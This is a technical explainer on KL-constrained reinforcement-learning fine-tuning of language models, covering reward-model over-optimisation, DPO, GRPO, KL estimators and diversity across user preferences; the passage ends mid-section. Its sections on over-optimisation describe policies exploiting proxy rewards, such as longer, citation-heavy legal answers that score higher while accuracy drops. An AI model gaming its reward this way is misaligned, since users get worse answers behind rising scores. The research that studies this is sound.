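# Constrained optimisation in reinforcement-learning fine-tuning of language models, and its effects on diversity and on users with different preferences

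## Preference training, over-optimisation and what robustness to users means

In the fine-tuning of language models, constrained optimisation means raising a model's score on some measure of quality while keeping another quantity within a limit. The score usually comes from a reward model, a second model trained on human comparisons to predict which responses people will like. Because the score is an imperfect measure of human judgement, raising it too far through reinforcement learning can make the responses worse. Developers therefore limit how far the model can move from its starting version, how high the reward score can rise, how narrow the range of answers can become, or how badly any group of users can fare. The choice of limit affects how varied the model's answers are and how well it serves people whose preferences differ from the average.

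### From comparisons to a trained model

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response y to a prompt x. In reinforcement learning, this rule is called a policy and written π(y | x). The standard way to train a policy on human judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), from OpenAI, used RLHF to train models to summarise Reddit posts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), also from OpenAI, extended it to instructions of all kinds and produced the InstructGPT models.

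Training began with supervised fine-tuning. About 40 contractors wrote the kind of responses the researchers wanted, and GPT-3, then OpenAI's general language model, learned to imitate them on about 13,000 prompts. The model from this stage usually serves as the reference policy, π_ref, which is the fixed model that later training keeps the policy close to.

Then came comparisons. Contractors ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt, and a ranking of nine contains 36 pairs. On these pairs the researchers fitted a reward model, a network with 6 billion parameters that takes a prompt and a response and outputs one number, r(x, y). The link between the numbers and the human choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

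P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The model predicts an even split when two responses have equal scores. It predicts that labellers choose the higher-scored response 73% of the time when the gap is one unit, and 88% when it is two. Fitting minimises −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) over the data, where y_w is the response the labeller chose and y_l is the one they rejected. The predictions and the loss depend only on differences between scores, so adding a constant to every score for a prompt changes neither.

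The formula has no term for who is judging. If 73% of labellers prefer response A to response B, the fitted gap is about one unit, whether the other 27% were careless or belong to a group that reliably prefers B. Such splits are common. Ouyang and colleagues' labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

In the last stage, reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to produce responses with high scores. The usual objective is

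maximise E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π || π_ref)

where the expectation runs over prompts and over the policy's own responses. The KL divergence is the average, over those responses, of log[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)]. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they separate; with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. A larger β holds the policy closer to the reference. Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the KL term: it deters the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output, and it keeps the outputs similar to those on which the reward model learned. The algorithm in both projects was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which samples responses, scores them and shifts probability towards the better ones in small steps. It worked well enough that labellers preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

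Direct preference optimisation (DPO) optimises the same objective without a separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) takes the known formula for the policy that maximises the penalised objective and solves it for the reward, which equals β log[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula, leaving a loss that a developer can minimise directly on the comparisons. Minimising it raises the probability of chosen responses relative to rejected ones, with no sampling from the policy during training.

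Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the learned reward model with a program that checks responses. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), where the program checked whether a mathematical answer was right or whether a response obeyed an explicit instruction. Most later work uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several responses to a prompt and rewards each by how it compares with the group's average. According to *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), Shao and colleagues introduced GRPO in 2024, and a year later Guo and colleagues showed that rewarding final outcomes alone can produce strong reasoning. Developers now combine these methods. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) says that leading models are trained in many rounds, sometimes with specialised models merged at the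 end.

### Over-optimisation

Reinforcement learning favours responses that the reward model scores highly, including responses unlike any in the reward model's training data. Stiennon and colleagues trained summarisation policies against one reward model at different values of β and asked labellers to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but stronger optimisation made them worse than the reward model predicted. Under the strongest optimisation, the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with human preferences.

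As Lambert explains in *Over Optimization*, an over-optimised policy really does get better at earning high scores, but those scores only approximate the intended goal. This differs from the usual kind of overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and badly on fresh examples of the same task.

Tracing the decline in detail takes far more human labels than most researchers can afford. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human labellers with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring one as preferred. The researchers trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels, then optimised a policy against a proxy and recorded both the proxy and gold scores during training.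 The proxies are deliberately smaller than the gold model to imitate human preferences too complex for any reward model to capture, as *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) notes of the same design.

Besides reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues tried best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from the unchanged policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. They plotted gold reward against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and found that two simple curves fit:

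- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b log d)
- best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b d)

The constants a and b differ between methods and depend on the proxy's size and data. (Gao and colleagues call them α and β, but here β is the penalty weight.) Both curves rise, peak and fall. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d* = exp(a/b − 1), and the gold reward returns to its starting level at about 2.7 d*, where the KL divergence is 7.4 times its value at the peak. The curves are empirical fits, and the one for reinforcement learning cannot hold near d = 0, where its slope is infinite. The researchers chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

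Over the same range the proxy score keeps climbing, and the gap between proxy and gold measures how much of the apparent progress is false. Noise alone cannot explain why gold reward falls. If the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, each extra unit of proxy reward still brings a fixed positive fraction of a unit of gold, Var(gold)/(Var(gold) + Var(noise)), so gold reward rises more slowly than the proxy but never falls. For gold reward to fall, the proxy's errors must get worse on the outputs that optimisation favours. For example, a reward model might learn that longer answers are better, because this was true in its training data, and keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

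*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates the same point with three responses. The worst has a probability of only 2% under the starting model but gets the highest reward. The reward looks informative on typical samples because it ranks the two common responses correctly, yet strong optimisation shifts probability to the rare bad one. An imperfect proxy can still be safe to optimise. In an example from *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), the proxy equals the true reward plus a constant, so it ranks every response correctly.

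Gao and colleagues got higher gold scores with larger proxies and more comparisons, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. Making the policy larger barely moved the peak in gold score. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early and did not raise the gold reward available at a given KL divergence. The paper's first author, posting on a forum as leogao, described this last result as sensitive to training settings and less certain than the others.

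How the safe distance depends on the amount of data was unclear until *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) modelled the relationship. In this model, M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats allow a gain in true reward of at most roughly σ√(2 min{K, log(pM)}), where σ is now the spread of true rewards and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the data, so ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more nats. The paper tested how the gain depends on M, using a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the predicted √(log M) fits the peak reward with an R² of 0.992. Growth in proportion to M or √M is clearly wrong (0.571 and 0.803), but log M fits almost as well (0.990), so the evidence for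 the square root is weaker than the evidence for the logarithm. The experiments reweighted or selected existing responses and did not train a policy.

DPO also over-optimises, even though it has no explicit reward model to exploit. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models of three sizes on Reddit summaries with DPO, IPO and SLiC. IPO replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared loss, and SLiC replaces it with a hinge loss. With GPT-4 as judge, win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. When β was small, performance often peaked after a quarter of the data. Gao's curve for reinforcement learning fits these win rates well, but a quadratic in d fits about equally well, so the fit is weak evidence for the curve's exact form. IPO over-optimised less than the other two methods, and the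 smallest model over-optimised most.

Another remedy is to collect new comparisons on the current policy's responses, retrain the reward model and repeat. Gao and colleagues predicted from their curve that k rounds would add b·d·log k to the final gold reward, assuming that a and b stay the same in every round. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds with small open models and a gold model of 7 billion parameters. Over-optimisation shrank with each round but never vanished, and for most methods the gains faded after three. Pooling the comparisons from all rounds and restarting each time from the supervised model worked best. Policies that continued from an over-optimised predecessor often failed to recover. The fading gains roughly agree with Gao's prediction, because a logarithm flattens quickly, but this is a loose check because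 restarting the policy breaks the prediction's assumptions.

Over-optimisation can also occur when the KL divergence is small. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a GRPO run on legal reasoning in which the proxy reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088 between steps 15 and 45, while accuracy on 84 held-out examples fell from 0.500 to 0.333. The logged KL divergence was still below 0.01, although GRPO software usually logs an average per token, so this figure is not directly comparable with Gao's. By the end of training, accuracy on a set of 320 examples had fallen by 43 percentage points, and the model's answers had become longer and contained more citations and legal phrases.

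### Constraints and penalties

Papers often call the objective with β "KL-constrained", but strictly it contains a penalty rather than a constraint. In a small example that shows the difference, a prompt has two possible responses, one plain and one flattering. The reference policy flatters with probability 0.1, and the reward model scores the plain response 0 and the flattering response 1. A trained policy that flatters with probability p has expected reward p, so with no penalty or constraint the best choice is p = 1.

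The constrained problem is to maximise the expected reward subject to KL(π || π_ref) ≤ 0.51 nats. The divergence grows as p rises above 0.1 and reaches the limit at p = 0.5, which is therefore the solution. The penalised problem, maximise p − β KL(π || π_ref), has the same solution when β is about 0.455, so the two problems are so far interchangeable.

Now suppose a retrained reward model scores the flattering response 2 instead of 1. Under the constraint, p stays at 0.5. Under the penalty, with β unchanged, p rises to 0.9 and the KL divergence to 1.76 nats. A developer who uses a penalty chooses β and finds out the divergence afterwards, while one who uses a constraint chooses the divergence and the weight must adjust, here doubling to about 0.91. This adjustable weight is the constraint's Lagrange multiplier. If the budget were 3 nats, more than even p = 1 requires, the multiplier would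 be zero and the constraint would have no effect. A penalty would still push the policy towards the reference model, however close it already was.

The same construction works with other constraints in place of the one on KL divergence, such as a minimum score on a second reward model or a minimum level of satisfaction for each group of users.

### Robust to what?

The gold-model experiments above all use a single judge to define quality. Real users disagree, and Ouyang and colleagues concluded that nobody can train one system to match everyone's preferences at once. Researchers may use "robust across user preferences" to describe any of three aims, and a model can meet one while failing another. For example, 60% of users might want a short answer to a question while 40% want a long one.

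One aim is to serve several groups at once. If 60% of users want brief answers and the rest want longer ones, a policy that always answers briefly satisfies the first group every time and the second group never. Answering briefly half the time and at length otherwise lowers the average satisfaction rate from 60% to 50%, but raises the rate for the worst-served group from 0% to 50%. Which policy is better depends on whether the developer maximises the average, the minimum across groups, or some weighted sum. Ouyang and colleagues suggested giving more weight to labellers from a minority group when a text affects that group disproportionately.

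Another aim is for a model to keep performing well when its users change. The preference distribution, meaning how preferences are spread across the people a model serves, may differ between training and use. If the product moves to a market where 70% want long answers, the always-brief policy falls from 60% satisfaction to 30%, while the even mixture stays at 50%. Ouyang and colleagues ran an early check of this kind. They split their labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6% for the unseen group, against 72.4% for labellers seen in training. The drop was small, but the groups were similar, since all the labellers had passed the same screening test and most were English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia.

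The remaining aim is steerability, the ability to adopt an individual's view when the prompt states it, such as by giving a short answer when the user asks for one. When users state their preferences, the model doesn't need to compromise between groups. Ouyang and colleagues suggested developing models that different groups could condition or prompt to represent them. But steerability doesn't help users who state no preference. The even mixture is resilient to a changing population, but it would frustrate users if it ignored half of all explicit requests.

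### Measuring diversity

A policy that has lost all but one kind of response can no longer offer a mixture, and may not produce the missing kinds even on request. Researchers therefore need a measure of diversity they can compute. Per-prompt diversity is the variation among several responses to the same prompt, averaged over prompts. It differs from variation across prompts, which can be high even if a model answers each prompt in only one way.

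Some measures of diversity depend only on wording. Expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams (EAD), one of the measures in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), divides the number of different word sequences in a set of responses by the number expected in text of that length. Responses that are worded differently therefore score well even when they all mean the same thing.

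For tasks with a checkable answer, researchers often use pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled responses is correct. If each response to a question is independently correct with probability q, pass@k for that question is 1 − (1 − q)^k. On a two-question test, a model A that always solves one question and never the other has a pass@1 of 50%, and so does a model B that solves each question half the time. At k = 10, model A still scores 50%, but model B scores above 99.9%. Pass@k depends on ability as well as diversity, so a model that gives many different answers scores zero if they are all wrong. For that reason, *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) pairs it with diff@k, the number of different final answers among k samples.

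The Vendi Score measures diversity of meaning. A separate model turns each of n responses into a vector, and the researcher records the similarity of every pair in an n-by-n table, where 1 means identical meaning. After dividing the table by n, the researcher computes its eigenvalues λᵢ, which sum to 1, and the score is exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ). The score behaves like a count of distinct responses, so ten identical responses score 1, ten with nothing in common score 10, and two unrelated groups of five identical responses score 2. It is only as reliable as the similarity measure. Essays for and against the same proposal share most of their subject matter, so a model that compares topics may rate them as near-duplicates.

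## Limiting distance from the starting model with KL divergence

Most preference training limits how far the policy can move from the reference policy, measured by KL divergence. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces this objective to work on optimal control in the 2000s. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues applied it to a language model trained on human judgements. They taught GPT-2 to continue passages from books in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style. Their labellers judged only the style, so the KL term also had to keep the text coherent and on topic.

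As before, the limit can be a penalty, which subtracts β KL(π || π_ref) from the expected reward, or a budget, which requires KL(π || π_ref) ≤ K nats.

### The optimal policy

The best policy under the penalty has an exact formula. For a single prompt, the penalised objective equals

−β E[log( π(y | x) / (π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β)) )]

The denominator inside the logarithm is nearly a policy, but its values over all responses sum to some number Z(x) instead of 1. Dividing by Z(x) turns it into one:

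π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The objective then becomes β log Z(x) − β KL(π || π*). The first term does not depend on the policy. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π = π*, so π* is the unique optimum. Lambert's *Lecture 10* calls π* the "reward-tilted reference". It gives each response its reference probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the response's reward.

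Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. A has a reference probability of 0.6 and a reward of 1.0. B and C have reference probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, and both have a reward of 1.2. Only differences in reward matter, so at β = 0.1 the formula multiplies the probabilities of B and C by exp(0.2/0.1), or about 7.39, and leaves A's unchanged. The three weights are 0.6, 2.22 and 0.74, and dividing each by their sum gives the third row of the table.

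| β | A | B | C | Expected reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no training | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 1.08 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.34 | 0.11 | 1.09 | 0.005 |
| 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.62 | 0.21 | 1.17 | 0.39 |
| 0.01 | about 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.20 | 0.92 |

At β = 0.01, A's probability is about three in a billion, even though B's reward is only 0.2 higher. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a difference of that size means that 55% of labellers prefer B to A. B stays exactly three times as likely as C at every β because their rewards are equal. The next section discusses how both facts affect diversity and minority views.

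A response with zero probability under the reference policy keeps zero probability under π*, whatever its reward. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes, language models rarely assign exactly zero probability to anything, but the probability of a whole response can be extremely small. Training that relies on sampling may never find such a response.

### How a budget sets β

Lowering β raises both the expected reward and the KL divergence of the optimal policy. If λ = 1/β, then as λ increases, the expected reward grows at the rate Var(r) and the KL divergence grows at the rate λ Var(r), where Var(r) is the variance of the reward under the optimal policy at that λ. Both keep rising as long as the policy produces responses with different rewards, so every KL budget that restricts the policy corresponds to exactly one β.

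In the example, a budget of 0.39 nats corresponds to β = 0.1, and a budget of 0.18 nats to β = 0.16. The limit has no effect once the budget exceeds 0.92 nats, which is −log 0.4, where 0.4 is the probability that the reference model gives one of the two best responses.

Dividing one rate by the other shows that, at the margin, each extra nat of budget adds β units of expected reward. At β = 0.1, raising the budget by 0.01 nats increases expected reward by about 0.001 units. Developers usually limit the average divergence across prompts, so the same β applies to every prompt. The policy then moves furthest on prompts where the reward model gives likely responses very different scores, and hardly moves where it gives them similar scores.

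Trained policies can fall short of this optimum. Ziegler and colleagues estimated the optimal trade-off between reward and KL divergence for a known reward by drawing many continuations from the reference policy and reweighting them by exp(r/β). After 2 million training continuations, their policy earned clearly less reward than the optimum at the same KL divergence. Longer training closed most of the gap.

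### Enforcing the limit during training

A language model generates a response one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. The probability of the response is the product of the token probabilities, so its log ratio is a sum over tokens:

log[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] = Σₜ log[π(yₜ | x, y₍<t₎)/π_ref(yₜ | x, y₍<t₎)]

Here y₍<t₎ means the tokens before position t. During training, a frozen copy of the reference policy computes its own probability for every token the policy samples. The penalty for each token is β times its log ratio. If the policy gives a token probability 0.5 and the reference gives it 0.25, the penalty is β log 2, or about 0.69β. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the reward model's score usually arrives only at the end of the response, while the penalty applies at every token.

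Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments they therefore chose a target K and adjusted β after each batch:

e = clip((KL − K)/K, −0.2, 0.2), then β ← β(1 + 0.1e)

The function clip(z, a, b) returns z if it lies between a and b, and otherwise the nearer limit. β rises when the divergence is above the target and falls when it is below. A higher β keeps the policy closer to the starting model. Each adjustment is at most 2%, so β needs at least 35 batches to double. Ziegler and colleagues used 24-token continuations and set targets of 6 nats for descriptive text and 10 nats for cheerful text.

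This feedback can arrive too late. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023), PPO with an adaptive β began to lose reward partway through training. The policy had moved so far from the starting model that the KL penalty dominated the reward. *Pixelis* (2026), on visual reasoning, uses a controller that also responds to accumulated error and the error's rate of change. It aims for 0.15 nats per token, with a range of 0.10 to 0.20. Per-token and per-response targets are easy to confuse. A target of 0.15 nats per token amounts to 3.6 nats over a 24-token response and 150 nats over a 1,000-token response.

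### Estimating the divergence

The exact KL divergence is a sum over all possible responses, which is far too many to compute. Training software therefore estimates it from the sampled ones. For a sampled response or token, let u be its probability under the reference policy divided by its probability under the current policy. The common estimators, the last two of which John Schulman described in a blog post, are:

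- K1 = −log u
- K2 = ½(log u)²
- K3 = u − 1 − log u

K1 is the log ratio itself, so it is correct on average, but individual values vary widely and can be negative. K3 adds u − 1 to K1. This term averages zero over the policy's samples, so K3 is also correct on average. K3 is never negative and generally varies less than K1. K2 is only approximately correct on average.

In the three-response example, the policy at β = 0.1 has a true KL divergence of 0.394. K1 gives −1.27 when the sample is A and 0.73 when it is B or C, while K3 gives 1.29 and 0.21 for the same cases. Both estimators average 0.394, but K1 has a standard deviation of 0.75 and K3 has one of 0.40. K2 averages 0.358, which is below the true value.

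A good estimate of the divergence can still push the policy in the wrong direction. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, found this error in several open-source projects and papers. Changing the model's weights affects the KL divergence by altering both the log ratio of each response and how often the policy produces that response. If a developer adds an estimator to the loss and differentiates it automatically, the resulting gradient includes only the change in the log ratios. If the developer instead subtracts the estimate from the reward, the reinforcement-learning gradient includes only the change in how often the policy produces each response.

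For K1 the first effect averages to zero, so subtracting K1 from the reward gives the correct gradient, and putting K1 in the loss adds only noise. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) compares the options by training a 7-billion-parameter model and an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. The table combines the theory with the paper's results from training the policy on its own fresh samples.

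| Estimator and place | Average gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | correct | stable |
| K1 in the loss | zero | often unstable |
| K3 in the reward | wrong | partial or complete collapse |
| K3 in the loss | that of a different divergence | stable, lower final accuracy |

The last row describes the standard GRPO implementation. Differentiating K3 gives the gradient of the forward KL, KL(π_ref || π), which averages over the reference policy's responses instead of the trained policy's. This also changes the optimal policy to β π_ref(y)/(c − r(y)), where the constant c makes the probabilities sum to 1. In the three-response example with β = 0.01, response A would keep a probability of about 3% instead of three in a billion. In a real language model, though, the software applies K3 token by token to text that the policy sampled, and Tang and Munos show that the result is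 not the gradient of any divergence between whole responses.

It is less clear how much this matters in practice. When Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics with β = 0.001, K3 in the loss and a correct gradient gave similar reward at each KL divergence. The two directions of KL nearly agree when the policies are close. Tang and Munos also trained the 8-billion model to imitate a 70-billion one. These two policies started far apart, and the correct gradient steadily reduced the divergence while K3 made little progress.

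Shah and colleagues found larger differences at β = 0.05. Using K1 in the reward instead of K3 in the loss raised the Qwen model's accuracy by a relative 6% on mathematics and 19% on college science questions, and the Llama model's by 16% and 4%. The direction of the divergence probably does not explain all of the difference, since a strong penalty should keep the policies close. Another possible cause is that K3 in the loss omits each token's effect on the divergence of later tokens, which K1 in the reward includes.

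Differentiating K2 also gives the correct gradient for a single choice, even though K2 is the only biased estimate of the three. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) uses an estimator with K3's value and K2's gradient. This works only when the samples come from the current policy. Large asynchronous systems sample responses from a copy of the model that is several updates old, so all four options in the table have biased gradients there. Even so, when Shah and colleagues trained models asynchronously, adding either K1 to the reward or K3 to the loss prevented the instability that appeared without a KL term.

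### Limits on each update

PPO and GRPO also limit how far the policy moves in a single update. After sampling a batch of responses from the current policy, π_old, the algorithm can take several training steps on that batch. Let ρₜ be the new probability of a sampled token divided by its probability under π_old. Let Aₜ be the advantage, which measures how much better the response did than expected. PPO maximises the sum over tokens of

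min( ρₜAₜ, clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aₜ )

Suppose ε = 0.2 and a token in a good response had probability 0.10. Raising it to 0.12 improves the objective, but raising it further does not, so the token's gradient becomes zero. For a token in a bad response that also started at 0.10, lowering the probability improves the objective only down to 0.08. The limit is one-sided, so if the probability of the good token has dropped to 0.05, raising it still improves the objective.

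GRPO keeps this formula and computes each response's advantage by comparing its reward with the group's average. In the version that *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026) describes, if one of four responses is correct and earns 1, its advantage is 0.75 and the others get −0.25. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) gives the full GRPO objective, which also subtracts β times an estimate of the KL divergence from the reference policy. The objective therefore limits each step and also penalises total distance from the reference policy.

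Clipping does nothing if the algorithm takes only one step per batch, because every ratio is then 1. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026) notes that one step is the default in TRL, a popular training library. The ratio is also a crude measure of change. A rare token whose probability goes from 0.001 to 0.002 has a ratio of 2 and loses its gradient, although only 0.1% of the total probability has moved. A common token can go from 0.85 to 0.99 and stay within the limit, because its ratio is only 1.16.

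Divergence proximal policy optimisation (DPPO), from *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), addresses this by estimating how far the whole distribution over next tokens has moved. It blocks an update only if that divergence exceeds a threshold and the update would push the token's probability further from its old value. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that this threshold is the same at every position in a response.

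All these methods measure how far the policy has moved from the one that produced the latest batch, so small steps can add up. If a token's probability starts at 0.01 and grows by 20% with each batch, it reaches 0.38 after 20 batches. Gao and colleagues found that, without a KL penalty, the divergence from the initial policy grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. PPO's limit on each step slowed this growth but did not stop it.

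### What the penalty does for over-optimisation

Early evidence on whether the KL penalty matters seems contradictory. Ouyang and colleagues reported that people rated InstructGPT models best when β was between 0.01 and 0.02, and poorly when it was 0 or 2. Yet Gao and colleagues, using the same kind of prompts, found the penalty no better than early stopping. The penalty even widened the gap between proxy and gold scores, so they set β to zero in all their other experiments.

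Both findings can be true because the two groups made different comparisons. Gao and colleagues compared policies at equal distances from the starting model, which in effect lets the run without a penalty stop at its best point. Ouyang and colleagues compared the models that training produced at each β, where a run with no penalty may do badly because it has gone past its peak. The penalty makes the policy settle at some distance instead of continuing to move, but a developer still needs to know which distance is safe, and choosing β is no easier than choosing when to stop. The studies also judged outputs differently, and a gold reward model may not penalise some of the odd text that human raters would mark down.

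PPO's limit on each step also slows movement away from the starting model. In the gold-model experiments, this seemed to lead to less over-optimisation than an explicit KL penalty, but Gao and colleagues could not explain why.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" warns against treating KL divergence as a universal measure of how much a policy has been optimised. Best-of-n sampling has a divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n from the original policy, so picking the best of 1,000 responses uses only 5.9 nats. Reinforcement learning used far more KL to reach the same reward. Some changes raise the divergence without affecting the reward, while a small, well-aimed change can greatly alter behaviour within a tight KL budget. A budget that suits one training method may therefore be far too loose or too strict for another.

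### Language drift and attainable reward

Reinforcement learning can also change how a model writes. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* tested whether a model of 1.5 billion parameters, rewarded for short answers, came to prefer shorter grammatical forms elsewhere. Of four constructions unlike those in training, only the genitive shifted, and only without the KL penalty (β = 0), not with β = 0.04. The evidence is limited because two of the other constructions did not shift at either setting, and the model already nearly always chose the short form of the last.

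Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, proved that for any limit on language drift, some looser limit allows a higher maximum reward. They consider models that write out their reasoning before answering. Language drift is the average over prompts of KL(human || model), where "human" is the distribution of reasoning and answers that people would write. The reward is the probability of a correct answer.

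The proof relies on people sometimes giving wrong answers. A model earns the maximum reward only if it puts all its probability on the most likely correct answer. But human text gives other answers some probability, and KL(human || model) is infinite if the model gives no probability to something that people write. Any finite limit on this divergence therefore requires the model to keep some chance of giving another answer, and a looser limit allows a smaller chance.

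The theorem does not establish how large the effect on reward is, and Sullivan and Koller did not test it experimentally. The definition does allow an exact calculation in a simple case, which shows that the limit matters most on problems people rarely solve. Suppose a question has one correct answer and the limit on KL divergence is 1 nat. If people answer correctly 90% of the time, a model can reduce its error rate to about two in a million, so the limit barely restricts accuracy. If people are right only 10% of the time, the same limit caps the model's accuracy at about 76%.

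The usual KL penalty differs in that it measures distance from the reference policy, and in the opposite direction. Under KL(π || π_ref), a policy can reach the maximum reward at a finite divergence. If the reference policy solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a policy that always solves it needs a divergence of only −log 0.001, or 6.9 nats. A limit below that value keeps the policy from reaching the maximum reward, but a higher limit need not.

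Sullivan and Koller tested a related claim, that RLVR causes more drift than supervised training when a task is new to the model. They trained three small models on school mathematics and asked other models to guess the final answers from partial reasoning. Llama and Gemma could barely do the task at first, and their reasoning was harder to follow after RLVR than after supervised training. Qwen already solved many of the problems, and its reasoning was almost equally easy to follow after either method.

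### Replacing the fixed reference with a refiner

A penalty for moving away from a fixed reference policy applies equally whether the model's new behaviour is better or worse. In *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner*, Ma, Pu and colleagues (2026) propose a constraint that applies only when the policy makes a mistake. The original model receives the policy's response with instructions to correct any errors and copy everything else word for word. Training adds a penalty of −η log π(corrected response | prompt), where η sets its strength, only if the corrected version earns a higher reward.

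The researchers first compared three versions of PPO on dialogue and programming, using a 3-billion-parameter model. With a fixed KL penalty, the reward and the divergence levelled off early. With no constraint, the reward rose and then collapsed. With the refiner, the reward kept rising while the model moved steadily further from the starting model.

They then added the refiner to DAPO, a variant of GRPO, and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to write code. Average pass@1 on four benchmarks was 25.2% before training, 29.3% after DAPO and 33.0% with the refiner. Training took 48% longer.

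The comparison with the KL penalty somewhat favours the refiner, because Ma and colleagues deliberately raised the learning rate until training with a fixed penalty began to collapse, and only then tuned the penalty. This tests their claim that a fixed reference fails when the policy has to move far, but it doesn't show how the methods compare under gentler settings. A high refiner weight also made rewards within each group of responses more alike and lowered the final reward.

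The refiner may offer little protection against over-optimisation. It can repair incoherent text, but training keeps a correction only if it raises the reward. This check is reasonable when the reward comes from unit tests, but a learned reward model, as in the dialogue experiment, would also pass corrections that exploit its errors, and nothing limits the total distance from the starting policy.

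### The KL term in current training

Many developers have dropped the KL penalty, especially for reasoning models and agents. According to Lambert, the developers of GLM-5 removed it to speed up learning, and the training recipes from Kimi K2 to Kimi K3 use neither a penalty nor a reference policy. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) cites four 2025 papers that report better performance without the penalty. In Shah and colleagues' mathematics runs, smaller values of β likewise gave higher accuracy. One reason developers drop the penalty is that a program that checks answers is harder to exploit than a learned reward model, so staying near the reward model's training data no longer matters.

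The penalty still helps in some settings. *Translation with Thought* (2026) found that a translation model trained with β = 0 wrote much shorter and less informative outputs. Quality was best at β between 0.001 and 0.005 and slightly worse at 0.02 and above. However, Lambert writes that in TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, a small KL penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final recipe uses β = 0.

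For such agents, developers now worry more about a mismatch between the policy that generates responses and the policy being trained on them. The two can differ because the generating policy uses older weights, or because separate software computes slightly different probabilities. In TMax, there was no instability in tasks with fewer than five turns, but it grew once tasks passed ten turns. Training for GLM-5 and Kimi therefore ignores the gradient from tokens whose probabilities differ too much between the two policies. Like clipping, this keeps individual updates reliable but does not limit how far the model ends up from its starting point.

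## Why the KL-constrained optimum favours one answer and the majority view

Stiennon and colleagues used the KL term partly to stop the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output. Researchers still disagree about whether it prevents this. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that developers commonly add the term to preserve a model's original diversity, but that some researchers blame it for losing that diversity. Much of the disagreement can be traced to the optimal policy from the previous section, which gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β).

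### From reward gaps to probability ratios

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, compare two responses to the same prompt under this policy. The normalising constant cancels, which leaves

log[π*(y₁)/π*(y₂)] = log[π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)] + [r(y₁) − r(y₂)]/β

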